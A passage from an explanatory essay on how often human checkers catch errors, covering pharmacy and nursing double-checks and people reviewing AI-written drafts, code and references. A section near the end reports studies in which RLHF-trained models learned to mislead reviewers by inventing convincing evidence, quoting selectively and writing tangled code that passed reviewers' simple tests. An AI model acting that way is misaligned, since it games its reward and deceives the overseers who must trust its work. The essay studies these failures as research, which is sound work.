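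| Errors found, out of five | Pharmacists | Expected at 83% per error (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 36 | 41 |
| Four | 49 | 42 |
| Three | 15 | 17 |
| Two or fewer | 3 | 4 |

The two columns are similar, so the test gives little reason to think that the pharmacists who missed an error were less careful than those who found all five. Many were probably less lucky, since a person who finds 83% of errors will find all five only 39% of the time.

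One planted error, on a label for the opioid painkiller pethidine, changed the dosing from every four hours to four times a day, which is two fewer doses in 24 hours. Three in ten pharmacists missed it. This was a meaning error, because both instructions look normal and contain the word "four".

The effect of distractions is less clear. The Pharmaceutical Journal reported that pharmacists averaged 90% without distraction and 70% when the researchers interrupted them for five minutes. But the doctoral thesis behind the experiment, *The effects of mental workload on medicines safety in a community pharmacy* (Family, 2013), concluded that distractions made the work more demanding without affecting detection. The journal's later figures cover only one kind of distraction, which may explain the disagreement, but an effect that appears for only one of several distractions is weaker evidence. Family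 also tested 93 pharmacy students, and high mental workload was associated with lower detection only among them. The students didn't do much worse overall. Three quarters of them missed at least one error, compared with two thirds of the pharmacists, according to C+D, a trade magazine for pharmacists.

All of these rates may be too high for everyday work. One in ten medicines in the Bath test was wrong, but Family cites published data putting dispensing errors at about 3%. People searching for weapons or tumours miss a larger share of them when they are rare. If the same is true of pharmacists checking medicines, they would miss a larger share of errors in an ordinary pharmacy than in the test. The 79% from the hospital, where 3.6% of doses were wrong, is consistent with this, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that rarity is the cause.

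### Where the figure of 95% comes from

Advice to pharmacists and nurses often includes a higher figure. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American patient-safety organisation, wrote in its newsletter in March 2003 that people find about 95% of all mistakes when they check the work of others. *Double Checks Are Worth the Time They Take*, a trade article published in Pharmacy Times that September, said that a checker misses about 5% of errors.

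David U's *Double-Checking* (2003), a column in a Canadian pharmacy journal, reprints the newsletter article with its references. The article cites a technical report by the psychologist Anthony Grasha and colleagues and a paper by Campbell and Facchinetti for the 95% figure. ISMP's newsletter article *Independent Double Checks* (2019) describes both. Grasha's group planted errors in medication carts and sample pharmacy orders, and Campbell's used control charts, which plot error rates over time, to monitor dispensing and checking. Pharmacy Times gives the range for planted errors as 93 to 97%.

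The claim about "all mistakes" therefore comes from two studies of dispensing. Neither measured how well nurses check at the bedside.

The 2003 newsletter also calculated that if 5% of prescriptions are wrong and the checker misses 5% of the errors, 0.25% of prescriptions will reach patients with an error. In 2019, ISMP listed a reduction from 5% to 0.25% as a result of the Campbell study. The study may have measured those rates, but ISMP seems to have presented the newsletter's hypothetical example as a finding. If the checker instead catches 79% of errors, as at Cina's hospital, 1.05% of prescriptions will still be wrong, about four times as many.

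In another entry in its table, ISMP mistakes an error rate for a detection rate. According to Pharmacy Times, pharmacists rechecked 5,700 completed prescriptions that were waiting for collection and found errors in 4.2% of them. ISMP's comment says they found 4.2% of the errors, which would mean they missed most of them.

ISMP summarises the studies in its table as showing that independent double-checks detect "up to 95%" of errors, but the table also includes much lower rates. In a study of anaesthesia, a second person detected 58% of drug errors. In a simulation by White and others, nurses making a second check found only 15% of wrong-patient errors with an ordinary checklist, but 80% with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identifiers. The radiologists who looked for a breast tumour improved by a similar amount when they had a list that included one.

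The 95% figure also applies only to other people's errors. In a pharmacy simulation described by Pharmacy Times, participants were significantly worse at finding their own errors.

### Why independence matters, and why it isn't enough

In ISMP's example of a primed double-check, a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague now expects to see five units. In an independent double-check, the colleague would work out the dose from the prescription and read the syringe before hearing the first nurse's answer.

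A checker who calculates a dose independently can still miss an error when comparing the result with the dose entered. In a case from the 2003 newsletter, a pharmacist correctly calculated that an infant needed 0.068 mL of interferon but typed 0.68 mL into the computer, ten times too much. A second pharmacist repeated the calculation and also got 0.068 mL, but misread the 0.68 on the screen as 0.068 because he expected to see his own answer.

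*Double-Checking* credits the engineer John Senders with distinguishing endogenous from exogenous errors, which helps explain which errors a second person will catch. Endogenous errors arise in one person's mind, such as a slip in arithmetic, and a colleague is unlikely to make the same slip at the same moment. Exogenous errors arise from something in the task, such as a decimal point that is hard to see on a screen or two drugs in similar boxes. Since the second person sees the same screen and the same boxes, both people can miss the same error even when neither has been told what to expect. Pfeiffer (2020) adds that both people may work in the same noise and be prone to the same biases, and that each may pay less attention because the other is checking too. A nurse who does spot an error may also hesitate to correct a more senior colleague.

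### Trials of a second nurse

For decades, hospitals required double-checks without good evidence of their effect. A review by Alsulami and others of studies up to October 2010 found 16 articles on double-checking, only three of which were quantitative. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review by Koyama and colleagues, found 13 studies. Seven compared errors under double and single checking, six reported only how often staff followed the rules, and none measured harm to patients. Koyama and colleagues rated three of the 13 as good and found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors.

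The largest trial, published in 1992, covered 129,234 doses of oral, inhaled or topical medicines on three wards for elderly patients. Wards switched between single and double checking, and errors fell from 2.98 per 1,000 doses with one nurse to 2.12 with two. That is a reduction of 29%, but errors also declined on all the wards as the trial went on, perhaps because staff knew about it. The trial also relied partly on incident reports. Koyama and colleagues put the usual rate of administration errors at 20 to 25% of doses, so the trial may have recorded only about one error in a hundred. (Its low-risk medicines and its definition of an error could account for some of that gap.)

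In a trial of 5,238 insulin injections, nurses in the double-checking group reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the medical records for errors in the other group. This difference would make double-checking look better than it was, yet its advantage was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for some nurses giving many of the injections.

Researchers in Finland watched nurses give 1,058 doses and compared what they saw with the patients' records. The odds of an error were 56% lower when two nurses had checked the dose. Koyama and colleagues rated this study as good, but the researchers did not assign the checks at random, so the double-checked doses may have differed from the others in other ways.

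The other good study comparing single and double checking is *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018). Pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses looked after a simulated patient. The researchers randomly assigned 21 pairs to give a drug that required a double check and 22 pairs to give one that required a single check. Each scenario contained a wrong dose and a wrong drug.

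| Planted error | Single check | Double check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose | 9% (2 of 22 pairs) | 33% (7 of 21 pairs) |
| Wrong drug | 54% | 100% |

The difference for the wrong dose could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.9 to 28. The result for the wrong drug was only just significant. The two groups also gave different drugs. The double-check group gave insulin and the single-check group gave the sedative midazolam, and nurses may be more suspicious of insulin regardless of the checking rules. Four of the pairs in the single-check group double-checked anyway.

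When two nurses checked in the simulation, every pair noticed the wrong drug, but two thirds still missed the wrong dose, which they could find only by calculating the correct dose from the patient's weight. In some pairs, the first nurse was right to worry, but the second reassured them.

### How nurses double-check on the ward

On real wards, nurses almost never double-check medicines independently. *Outdated, overused and ineffective* (Westbrook, 2026) summarises an observational study by Westbrook's group in a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these.

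| What happened when policy required an independent check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double-check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double-check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

The observers called a check primed if one nurse told the other what to expect at even one step, so some of the 3,296 primed checks may have been mostly independent. The hospital's policy explained step by step how to check independently and included a flow chart, so vague instructions don't explain the priming.

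A reviewer who didn't know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. The reviewer found 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. These rates are high because any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy counted as an error, and one dose could involve several. After adjustment for differences between the nurses, patients and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 21% higher. Primed checks could therefore have a modest benefit that the study couldn't detect because only 231 doses lacked a full check. There were only 36 independent checks, too few to test whether they reduce errors.

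Double-checking seemed to help when nurses chose to do it. For medicines that didn't require a second check, there were 29 errors per 100 doses when nurses had asked for one and 37 when they hadn't, a statistically significant difference. The nurses who asked tended to have less than two years' experience. They may have asked when they were unsure, which would give the second nurse a reason to look closely. But they may also have been more careful in general, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

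Hospitals in England often don't explain what an independent check is. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 hospital trusts. All of them required double-checks for controlled drugs, and 78% required them for all medicines given to children. While 63% said the check must be independent, only 26% explained how to do that or why it matters. Of 48 medication safety officers who answered a survey, 4% said staff always followed the policy. One officer complained that nurses ask a colleague to "check this morphine" instead of asking what the drug is.

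ISMP cites a 2016 study in which three quarters of practitioners preferred to do double-checks jointly, and only a quarter thought independence was essential. In the simulation described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, the median participant performed one of the seven items in a double-check. A second nurse's signature is therefore poor evidence of an independent check, as *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, also points out.

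### A trial of independent double-checks

Independent checks were too rare to study on wards, so Westbrook's group arranged them in a simulation, published in March 2026. In 41 two-hour sessions, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs to give sets of medicines that contained planted errors. Each pair used single checks for some sets and independent double-checks for others. The researchers randomised the order of the two kinds of check and the sets of medicines.

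The nurses gave 1,160 doses, with 640 opportunities to detect an error, and found 72.2% of the errors (95% confidence interval 68.6 to 75.5%). Single checks found 66.3% (60.9 to 71.4%) and independent double-checks found 77.7% (72.9 to 81.9%), a difference of about 11 percentage points. After adjustment, the researchers estimated that the detection rate was 11% higher in relative terms with double-checking (interval 1 to 21%), a smaller gain than the raw rates suggest. Double-checking also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

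The average conceals a large difference between less and more experienced nurses.

| Clinical experience | Single check | Independent double-check | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under five years | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

Only the experienced nurses benefited. They also had more room for improvement, because they found significantly fewer errors alone than the early-career nurses did. Perhaps experienced nurses check familiar medicines quickly when alone, and a formal procedure slows them down, but the trial didn't test that explanation.

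A simulation with this many errors favours any kind of checking. The trial also made nurses check independently, which they rarely do at work. The 77.7% is therefore closer to what two nurses can achieve than to what they usually achieve.

### How much the two nurses' misses overlap

If two nurses each missed 33.7% of the errors independently, both would miss 11.4%, so the pair would find 88.6%. The pairs found 77.7%, which means they caught about a third of the errors that one nurse working alone would have missed. The second reader of Dutch mammograms also caught about a third of the cancers that the first had missed.

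The size of the shortfall gives a correlation between the two nurses' misses. If m is the miss rate of one nurse and B is the share of errors that both miss,

correlation = (B − m²) / [m(1 − m)]

The correlation here is (0.223 − 0.114) / (0.337 × 0.663), or about 0.49. A correlation of 0 would mean the two nurses missed errors independently, and 1 would mean they missed exactly the same ones. The same formula gives about 0.27 for the code readers in the first railway program and 0.54 for the Dutch mammograms.

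The calculation assumes that the nurses were equally able, that each performed as well in a pair as alone, and that a pair found an error if either nurse did. If pairs were scored more strictly, an error that one nurse noticed but let go in deference to the other would count as missed, and the correlation of 0.49 would partly reflect deference as well as errors that both nurses overlooked. The estimate is also imprecise, since the extremes of the two confidence intervals give correlations from 0.1 to 0.9.

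Individuals probably perform less well in a pair than alone. Social loafing is the tendency to make less effort when others share a task. To test for it, the researchers compared how many errors nurses found when checking alone with how many they found as the first checker of a pair. Westbrook reports that nurses were 10% less likely to detect an error when working in pairs. This figure must refer to individual nurses, because pairs as a whole found more errors than nurses working alone.

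If both members of a pair found 10% fewer errors than they would alone, each found about 60% of the errors. Two independent checkers would then find 84% between them, rather than 88.6%. Reduced effort would account for nearly half of the shortfall, and the correlation between the nurses' misses would fall from 0.49 to about 0.25. That is close to the correlation for the code readers, who worked alone, so theirs reflects only the difficulty of the faults. The match may be a coincidence, and the trial measured the drop only for first checkers. Second checkers could reduce their effort more, because they know that someone has already looked.

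The early-career nurses provide clearer evidence that effort fell. They missed 27% of errors when they checked alone, but 33% got through with a double-check. Shared misses can't explain this, because the pair would still have found 73% even if the second nurse had missed everything the first one missed. The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, these nurses must have found fewer errors in a pair than they would have found alone. The direct comparison supports this, since their detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first checker. First checkers therefore found about 58% of errors, and the second check raised the total to only 67%.

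Among the experienced nurses, a second check cut the share of errors missed from 37% to 18%, which implies a correlation of only 0.17. A single value for "nurses" therefore combines this group with another in which the second check had no measurable effect.

People also put less effort into other shared checks. According to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people who monitored a simulated chemical plant verified fewer automated decisions when they had a partner. In one such study, the drop was so large that the two partners together verified no more decisions than one person alone. An independent double-check prevents priming because neither nurse knows the other's answer, but both still have a reason to put in less effort because they know someone else will check.

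### Should hospitals require a second check?

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends that hospitals reserve independent double-checks for a few tasks in which an error could do serious harm, such as giving chemotherapy or intravenous opioids, insulin or heparin. It doesn't recommend them even for every high-risk drug. If staff have to double-check too often, they run short of time and start checking by rote. Hospitals should also consider what each check is meant to catch. A barcode scanner is more reliable than a nurse at confirming the drug and the patient, but a second nurse may be the best way to catch a wrongly programmed infusion pump.

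ISMP warns that repeated checks may all cover the same thing. In its example, a nurse has to calculate a cancer patient's body surface area after a prescriber, a computer, a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists have already done so. Nobody has checked whether the chemotherapy is due on that day of that treatment cycle. Checking the timing would be a better use of the nurse's time, because the earlier checks couldn't have caught a timing error.

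ISMP replied to Koyama and colleagues' review within two months of its publication, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. Its strongest objection was that most of the studies had not tested the kind of double-checking it recommends. Few separated independent from primed checks, and more than half covered all kinds of medicine. Koyama and colleagues had also argued that double-checks could prevent little harm, because only about 1 to 4% of administration errors injure anyone. ISMP answered that this average is a poor guide to the risk from the drugs most likely to kill.

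Its claim that all seven comparative studies showed fewer errors with double-checking is weaker. In one of them, 9 of 10 errors reached patients despite double-checks, compared with 16 of 23 with single checks. Those numbers are too small to count against double-checking, but they don't support it either.

The trial has since weakened Westbrook's argument by showing that independent double-checks can find more errors, which no earlier study had established. But it also strengthened the argument, because nurses in the trial overwhelmingly said that they couldn't check that way on a busy ward. Westbrook estimates that each second check takes six to nine minutes. Looking for a colleague can also delay pain relief or antibiotics. Westbrook wants hospitals to stop making double-checks mandatory and let nurses decide when they need one. The lower error rate for optional checks gives that proposal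 some support. Early-career nurses, who would presumably ask most often, gained nothing from a second check in the trial, but the researchers had imposed those checks.

In a 2024 study that Westbrook describes, an American children's intensive care unit stopped requiring double-checks for high-risk medicines. Errors, deaths and length of stay did not increase over 40 months and 4,417 patients. This suggests the change had no large harmful effect, but a unit of that size could easily miss a small rise in rare, serious errors, which are the ones ISMP worries about most.

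Both sides would limit double-checking, but they disagree about who should decide when it is needed. No trial has compared ISMP's short list of mandatory checks with leaving the choice to nurses. A study listed in the clinical research registry ISRCTN (2026) will reduce routine double-checks in six clinical services across three English hospital trusts, in preparation for a larger trial. Observers will record medication errors before and after the change, and the study is due to finish in April 2028.

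## People reviewing the work of AI systems

A doctor who reviews a message drafted by AI starts with a finished answer, as a nurse does in a primed double-check. Only a few studies have measured how many errors people catch when they review this way. In the study closest to everyday office work, physicians caught about a third of the errors.

### Twenty physicians and four faulty drafts

More than 100 health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, which doctors then edit and send. Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors edit these drafts in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained errors.

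Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the errors. Two were inaccuracies: a misspelled medicine name and outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. The other two were omissions. One reply did not address urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The other gave only general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

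Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to the medical reference service epocrates. On average, physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty drafts and caught about 33%. Only one physician dealt with all four errors.

Seven to nine physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged, and another four to eight edited it but left the error in. Between a third and a half of the misses therefore came from people who had read the draft closely enough to edit it.

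At most seven of the 20 physicians (35%) corrected the misspelled medicine, which should have been the easiest error to find. By comparison, Shafto's proofreaders corrected 76% of misspellings. The physicians were reading for medical content, which also lowered detection in Harris and Perfetti's experiment, and some may have thought the misspelling too small to matter. Five physicians caught the child's ketoacidosis. With so few people, the difference between five and seven doesn't show that omissions were harder to find than inaccuracies. These omissions were easier to spot than a cost missing from a spreadsheet, since the patient's message mentioned the symptoms that the reply didn't address.

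Omissions matter because AI systems make many of them. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites Asgari and colleagues' study of 12,999 sentences in clinical notes, in which AI had a 1.47% rate of invented content and a 3.45% rate of omissions.

In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that the good drafts made the physicians less watchful. That is possible, but the experiment can't show how much the AI contributed, because no group reviewed the same replies under a colleague's name. The published rates also don't include false alarms, such as needless changes to good drafts. The physicians may have been less careful than they are at work, because a careless reply couldn't harm a patient.

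Records from real clinics can't show how often doctors miss errors in AI drafts, because they contain only the corrections that doctors made. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors. In one conversation, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea, and the AI's draft suggested changes to her diet. Her physician deleted the suggestion and asked whether she might be pregnant.

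### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

An experiment with mammograms gives both detection and false alarm rates. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first 10 of these ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

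| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is a minimum detection rate, because it counts only radiologists who gave the correct rating after a wrong suggestion. Others may have rejected the suggestion but chosen another wrong rating. Going by the middle column, radiologists overruled 18 to 20% of right suggestions, which is their false alarm rate. The least experienced group was about as likely to overrule a right suggestion as to correct a wrong one.

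Experience helped a good deal here, though it often didn't in studies of second findings and unexpected objects. Perhaps very experienced readers form a firm opinion before they consider the suggestion. Even so, more than half of the wrong suggestions misled them. They would probably stop trusting a real product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the percentages may not apply in clinics.

### The same work with and without an AI label

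People might check AI work less carefully because they trust machines, or more carefully because they don't. Researchers can separate these effects from the quality of the work by showing everyone the same material and changing only whether it is labeled as the work of an AI or a person.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) studied how 32 software practitioners from 20 organisations reviewed code. The researchers took code that people had written before AI coding tools were common, planted faults in it, and told participants that an invented tool, CodeForgeAI, had produced certain parts. Each participant reviewed four files of about 77 lines each, with up to 10 minutes per file, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

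Participants looked longer at code with the AI label, by up to 60% for the more complex parts. The researchers measured thoroughness by the length of the jumps between the points participants looked at, and this stayed about the same. Most participants (20 of 32) said they had applied the same criteria to both. Khojah and colleagues chose not to score how many faults participants found, so the experiment doesn't show whether the extra time helped. There is some reason to expect it did, because an earlier study they cite found that programmers who looked longer at faulty code also found more bugs.

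In a larger experiment, *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 Americans rated 32 comments on news articles for logical accuracy, on a scale of one to five. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. Each participant saw either the same label on every comment or no label.

Participants who believed that a person had written the comments rated the fallacious ones 3.35 on average, compared with 2.53 among those who believed AI had written them and 2.40 among those who saw no label. The labels made no difference to ratings of the sound comments, which suggests that the human label made people more lenient toward fallacies, rather than the AI label simply making them harsher. Participants who believed the author was human also finished about three minutes sooner.

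These ratings can't be converted into a detection rate, and a comment under a news story is very different from a medical draft. Still, the result counts against the idea that people generally judge AI less strictly than they judge other people. A physician reviewing a colleague's draft might miss as many errors as Biro's participants did, or more.

### Invented references

Invented references are among the easiest AI errors to check, because anyone can search for the title. AI systems sometimes cite papers that don't exist, and authors include these references without looking them up. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from four large collections of scientific papers. Some references had always failed to match a known publication, because of odd formatting or obscure sources, so the researchers counted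 only the rise above that earlier level as invented. They estimated about 147,000 invented references for 2025.

They then measured how many of these got through two kinds of screening:

- At arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before publication, 78.8% of the non-existent references passed moderation.
- Among 2,241 biology preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still there in the published version.

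That gives detection rates of at most 21% and 15%. The true rates are probably lower, because moderators may have rejected a paper for other reasons and authors may have dropped a reference without noticing that it was false.

These rates mostly show what happens when nobody is assigned to check references. arXiv moderators don't routinely examine reference lists, and journal reviewers concentrate on methods and results. A reviewer who looked up every title would presumably find nearly all of the invented ones. In the terms used for factory inspectors, reviewers miss them through a failure of search (not looking) and hardly ever through a failure of decision (looking but misjudging).

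Adding more reviewers doesn't help much if none of them checks the references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. The count leaves out papers that reviewers rejected, so it doesn't give a detection rate. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found that suspect references at computational linguistics conferences were more common among submissions than among accepted papers, so reviewing did filter out some of them. Reviewers may have rejected those papers for other weaknesses, if papers with invented references also tend to be weak in other ways.

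Zhao and colleagues point out that citing a real paper for something it doesn't say is a more common problem and much harder to detect. The title turns up in a search, so only someone who reads the source will notice the error.

### Fluent text hides the usual warnings

Careless human work often contains misspellings and clumsy sentences, which suggest that the author was in a hurry and may lead a reader to check the figures more closely. AI systems write fluently whether or not the content is right, so a reviewer doesn't get this warning. The errors left to find are errors of meaning and omissions, the kinds that people find least often in any text.

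Spinellis explains in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that errors in AI-written programs are hard to spot. A language model builds code from the most probable continuations, so a faulty line tends to look like what a programmer expects to see. Proofreaders are similarly more likely to overlook a misspelling in a predictable word.

It is plausible that fluent, confident wording makes people accept more wrong advice, but researchers have hardly tested this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it as a concern that none of its studies had examined directly. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), based on people's evaluations of several language models, attributes undetected errors to plausible wording, mental shortcuts and the effort of checking. It leaves experiments that could separate these causes to future work.

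In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians who rated summaries of simulated patient records reported about as many inaccuracies in those by AI (11) as in those by other clinicians (12). One AI summary gave worsening disease as the reason a doctor had raised the dose of a diabetes drug. According to the full record, the doctor had raised it because the patient was tolerating the drug well, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. A reader could find that error only by checking the record. The similar counts don't establish that errors were equally easy to find in both sets, because nobody knows how many each set contained.

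### Training that favours errors people miss

The way companies train language models could also make errors harder to find. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and the developer then trains the first model to score well. An error lowers the score only if raters notice it.

Even if this training worked well, reviewers would catch a smaller share of the remaining errors. Suppose that a model makes 100 errors, half easy and half hard, with the same miss rates as the auditors' invoices (10% and 50%). Reviewers catch 70 of them, 45 easy and 25 hard. If training removes that many of each kind, 5 easy errors and 25 hard ones remain, and reviewers catch about 17 of those 30, or 57%. The detection rate falls, but so does the number of errors that get past reviewers, from 30 to 13. The main danger is that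 a model learns to make its errors convincing without making fewer of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this in an early test with two small models, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The other wrote short programs. Thirty-five freelance reviewers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide whether each answer to a question was right. Ten engineering and computer science students had 10 minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. Reviewers earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

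| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers caught before RLHF | Wrong answers caught after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; predicted verdicts on similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Questions; general preferences of chatbot users | 53% | 30% |
| Programs; passing two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after training, but the share that reviewers approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Reviewers spent slightly longer on each program the models wrote after training (558 seconds, compared with 540 before) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't putting in less effort.

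False alarms were also common. Before training, reviewers misjudged 31.3% of all programs but accepted only 29.6% of the wrong ones, so they must have rejected at least about a third of the correct ones. (The two figures cover slightly different sets of programs.) Their d′ was therefore about 1 at best, lower than the nuclear weapons inspectors'.

Wen and colleagues also looked at how the trained models misled people. The question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, quoted selectively from the passage, and no longer contradicted itself partway through an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code that reviewers found hard to follow, so they relied on their own simple tests, which the code often passed. In one case, the reviewer's tests found errors in the untrained model's program, which passed 58% of the full set of tests, but found none in the trained model's program,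 which passed only 27%.

The study's design partly explains the size of these effects. A passage of 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) is roughly 3,700 words, which nobody can read properly in three minutes, so reviewers had to rely on the model's argument. The researchers had also noticed that people tend to run only two or three simple tests on a program, and they designed the reward for programs to imitate that habit. When they trained models to be correct instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often. The study therefore shows what can go wrong when the reward depends on a hasty reviewer. It is weak evidence of how often current models mislead reviewers, because they are far more capable and developers can check much of their code and mathematics automatically.

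Later work supports part of the finding. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a simulated marketplace, it also increased four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression. The experiment did not measure how many errors people caught.

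### Using AI critics to find errors

If people miss most of the errors in AI work, another AI system might catch some of those errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 they trained to critique code.

McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in code written by ChatGPT, so that they had known errors to test for. They asked the contractors to choose bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. Other contractors from the same pool, with a median of five years' experience in Python programming, then reviewed the code, spending about 50 minutes on each piece. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers, even though the bugs had been chosen to be hard for an AI. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers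 did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know the specialised software that some programs used.

The critics also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, with fewer false or trivial comments than the critic alone. But these joint reviews were no more complete than the critic's own. The contractors often deleted comments and seldom added any. In effect, they checked the errors that the critic reported instead of searching for others, so they were likely to miss any that it missed.

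OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one contractor had already rated flawless, most of which wasn't code. Where the critic reported a problem, people who read its criticism agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Second contractors who rated "flawless" answers without a critic judged only 6% to be that poor. The comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers it flagged. In the other 76%, the criticism was wrong or the problem was minor, so a reviewer had to read about four criticisms to find one serious error.

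Critics have improved since then, and they can now examine material that human reviewers rarely open. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the authors' code. One wrote that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened it, and that the paper's core data were wrong if the criticism was right. Confirming such a criticism is hard work. Another scientist hadn't read all of the code but thought the AI was correct, and a third used a different AI tool to check.

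AI critics miss bugs too. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), they found anywhere from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on the model and the subject. The hardest bugs to find broke a professional convention that wasn't evident from the code, such as which method an insurer uses to count the days in a year. The percentages are rough because each experiment used only five short functions, but a critic will miss the same bugs as the AI that wrote the code if both lack the knowledge needed to recognize them.

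An AI assistant does not always help people find errors. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), Brodeur and colleagues had teams try to reproduce published social science results and look for mistakes in the original analyses. Teams with AI help did about as well as teams without it on most measures, but found significantly fewer major coding errors. Teams in which AI took the lead reproduced only 37% of the results and found fewer errors of every kind. The researchers call this figure a lower bound on what AI can do. The errors in this study were other researchers' mistakes, and people may do better or worse when checking analyses written by AI. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) found enormous errors in statistical analyses by OpenAI's Codex 5.2, and calls it an open question how reliably people can spot such failures.

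### Showing evidence or giving a verdict

Part of the disagreement over AI assistance may come from what the assistant shows. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked people to check facts in AI answers. An AI assistant made them more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed its own verdict, an explanation and its confidence level. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

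An experiment on translation had a similar result. *Should I Share this Translation?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) tested 73 English speakers who knew little Spanish. They judged 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance, each first unaided and then with one of four aids. Half of the translations were safe to share, and the rest contained errors that called for a bilingual reviewer. The whole task typically took 15 minutes.

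| Aid | Correct decisions with the aid | Decisions changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI highlights errors in the Spanish | 65% | 10% |
| AI explains how good the translation is | 69% | 13% |
| Software translates the Spanish back into English | 72% | 7% |
| Questions answered from the original and from the back-translation | 77% | 8% |

All the aids except the highlights significantly improved people's decisions. The two that let people compare English with English led to fewer changes for the worse than the two that gave an assessment. With every aid except the written explanation, people were still better at recognising good translations than faulty ones. Since half the translations were faulty, the detection rate must have been below 77% even with the best aid, and the false alarm rate below 23%.

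Knowing both languages doesn't guarantee a thorough correction either. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), automatic quality scores rose very little after translators and language-technology specialists edited machine translations, though such scores don't always reflect real improvements. The worse the machine's draft, the worse the translators' finished version tended to be.

Whether an AI aid helps reviewers depends only partly on whether it gives a verdict or supplies evidence. A verdict turns the review into a primed double-check, while evidence leaves the reviewer to reach a conclusion independently. Yet the AI in the Swedish screening trial also gave a verdict, by marking suspicious areas, and detection improved. Those radiologists could examine the marked areas themselves, whereas a person who sees a highlighted phrase in a language they can't read can't tell whether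 the AI is right.

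## Estimating how many AI errors reviewers would miss

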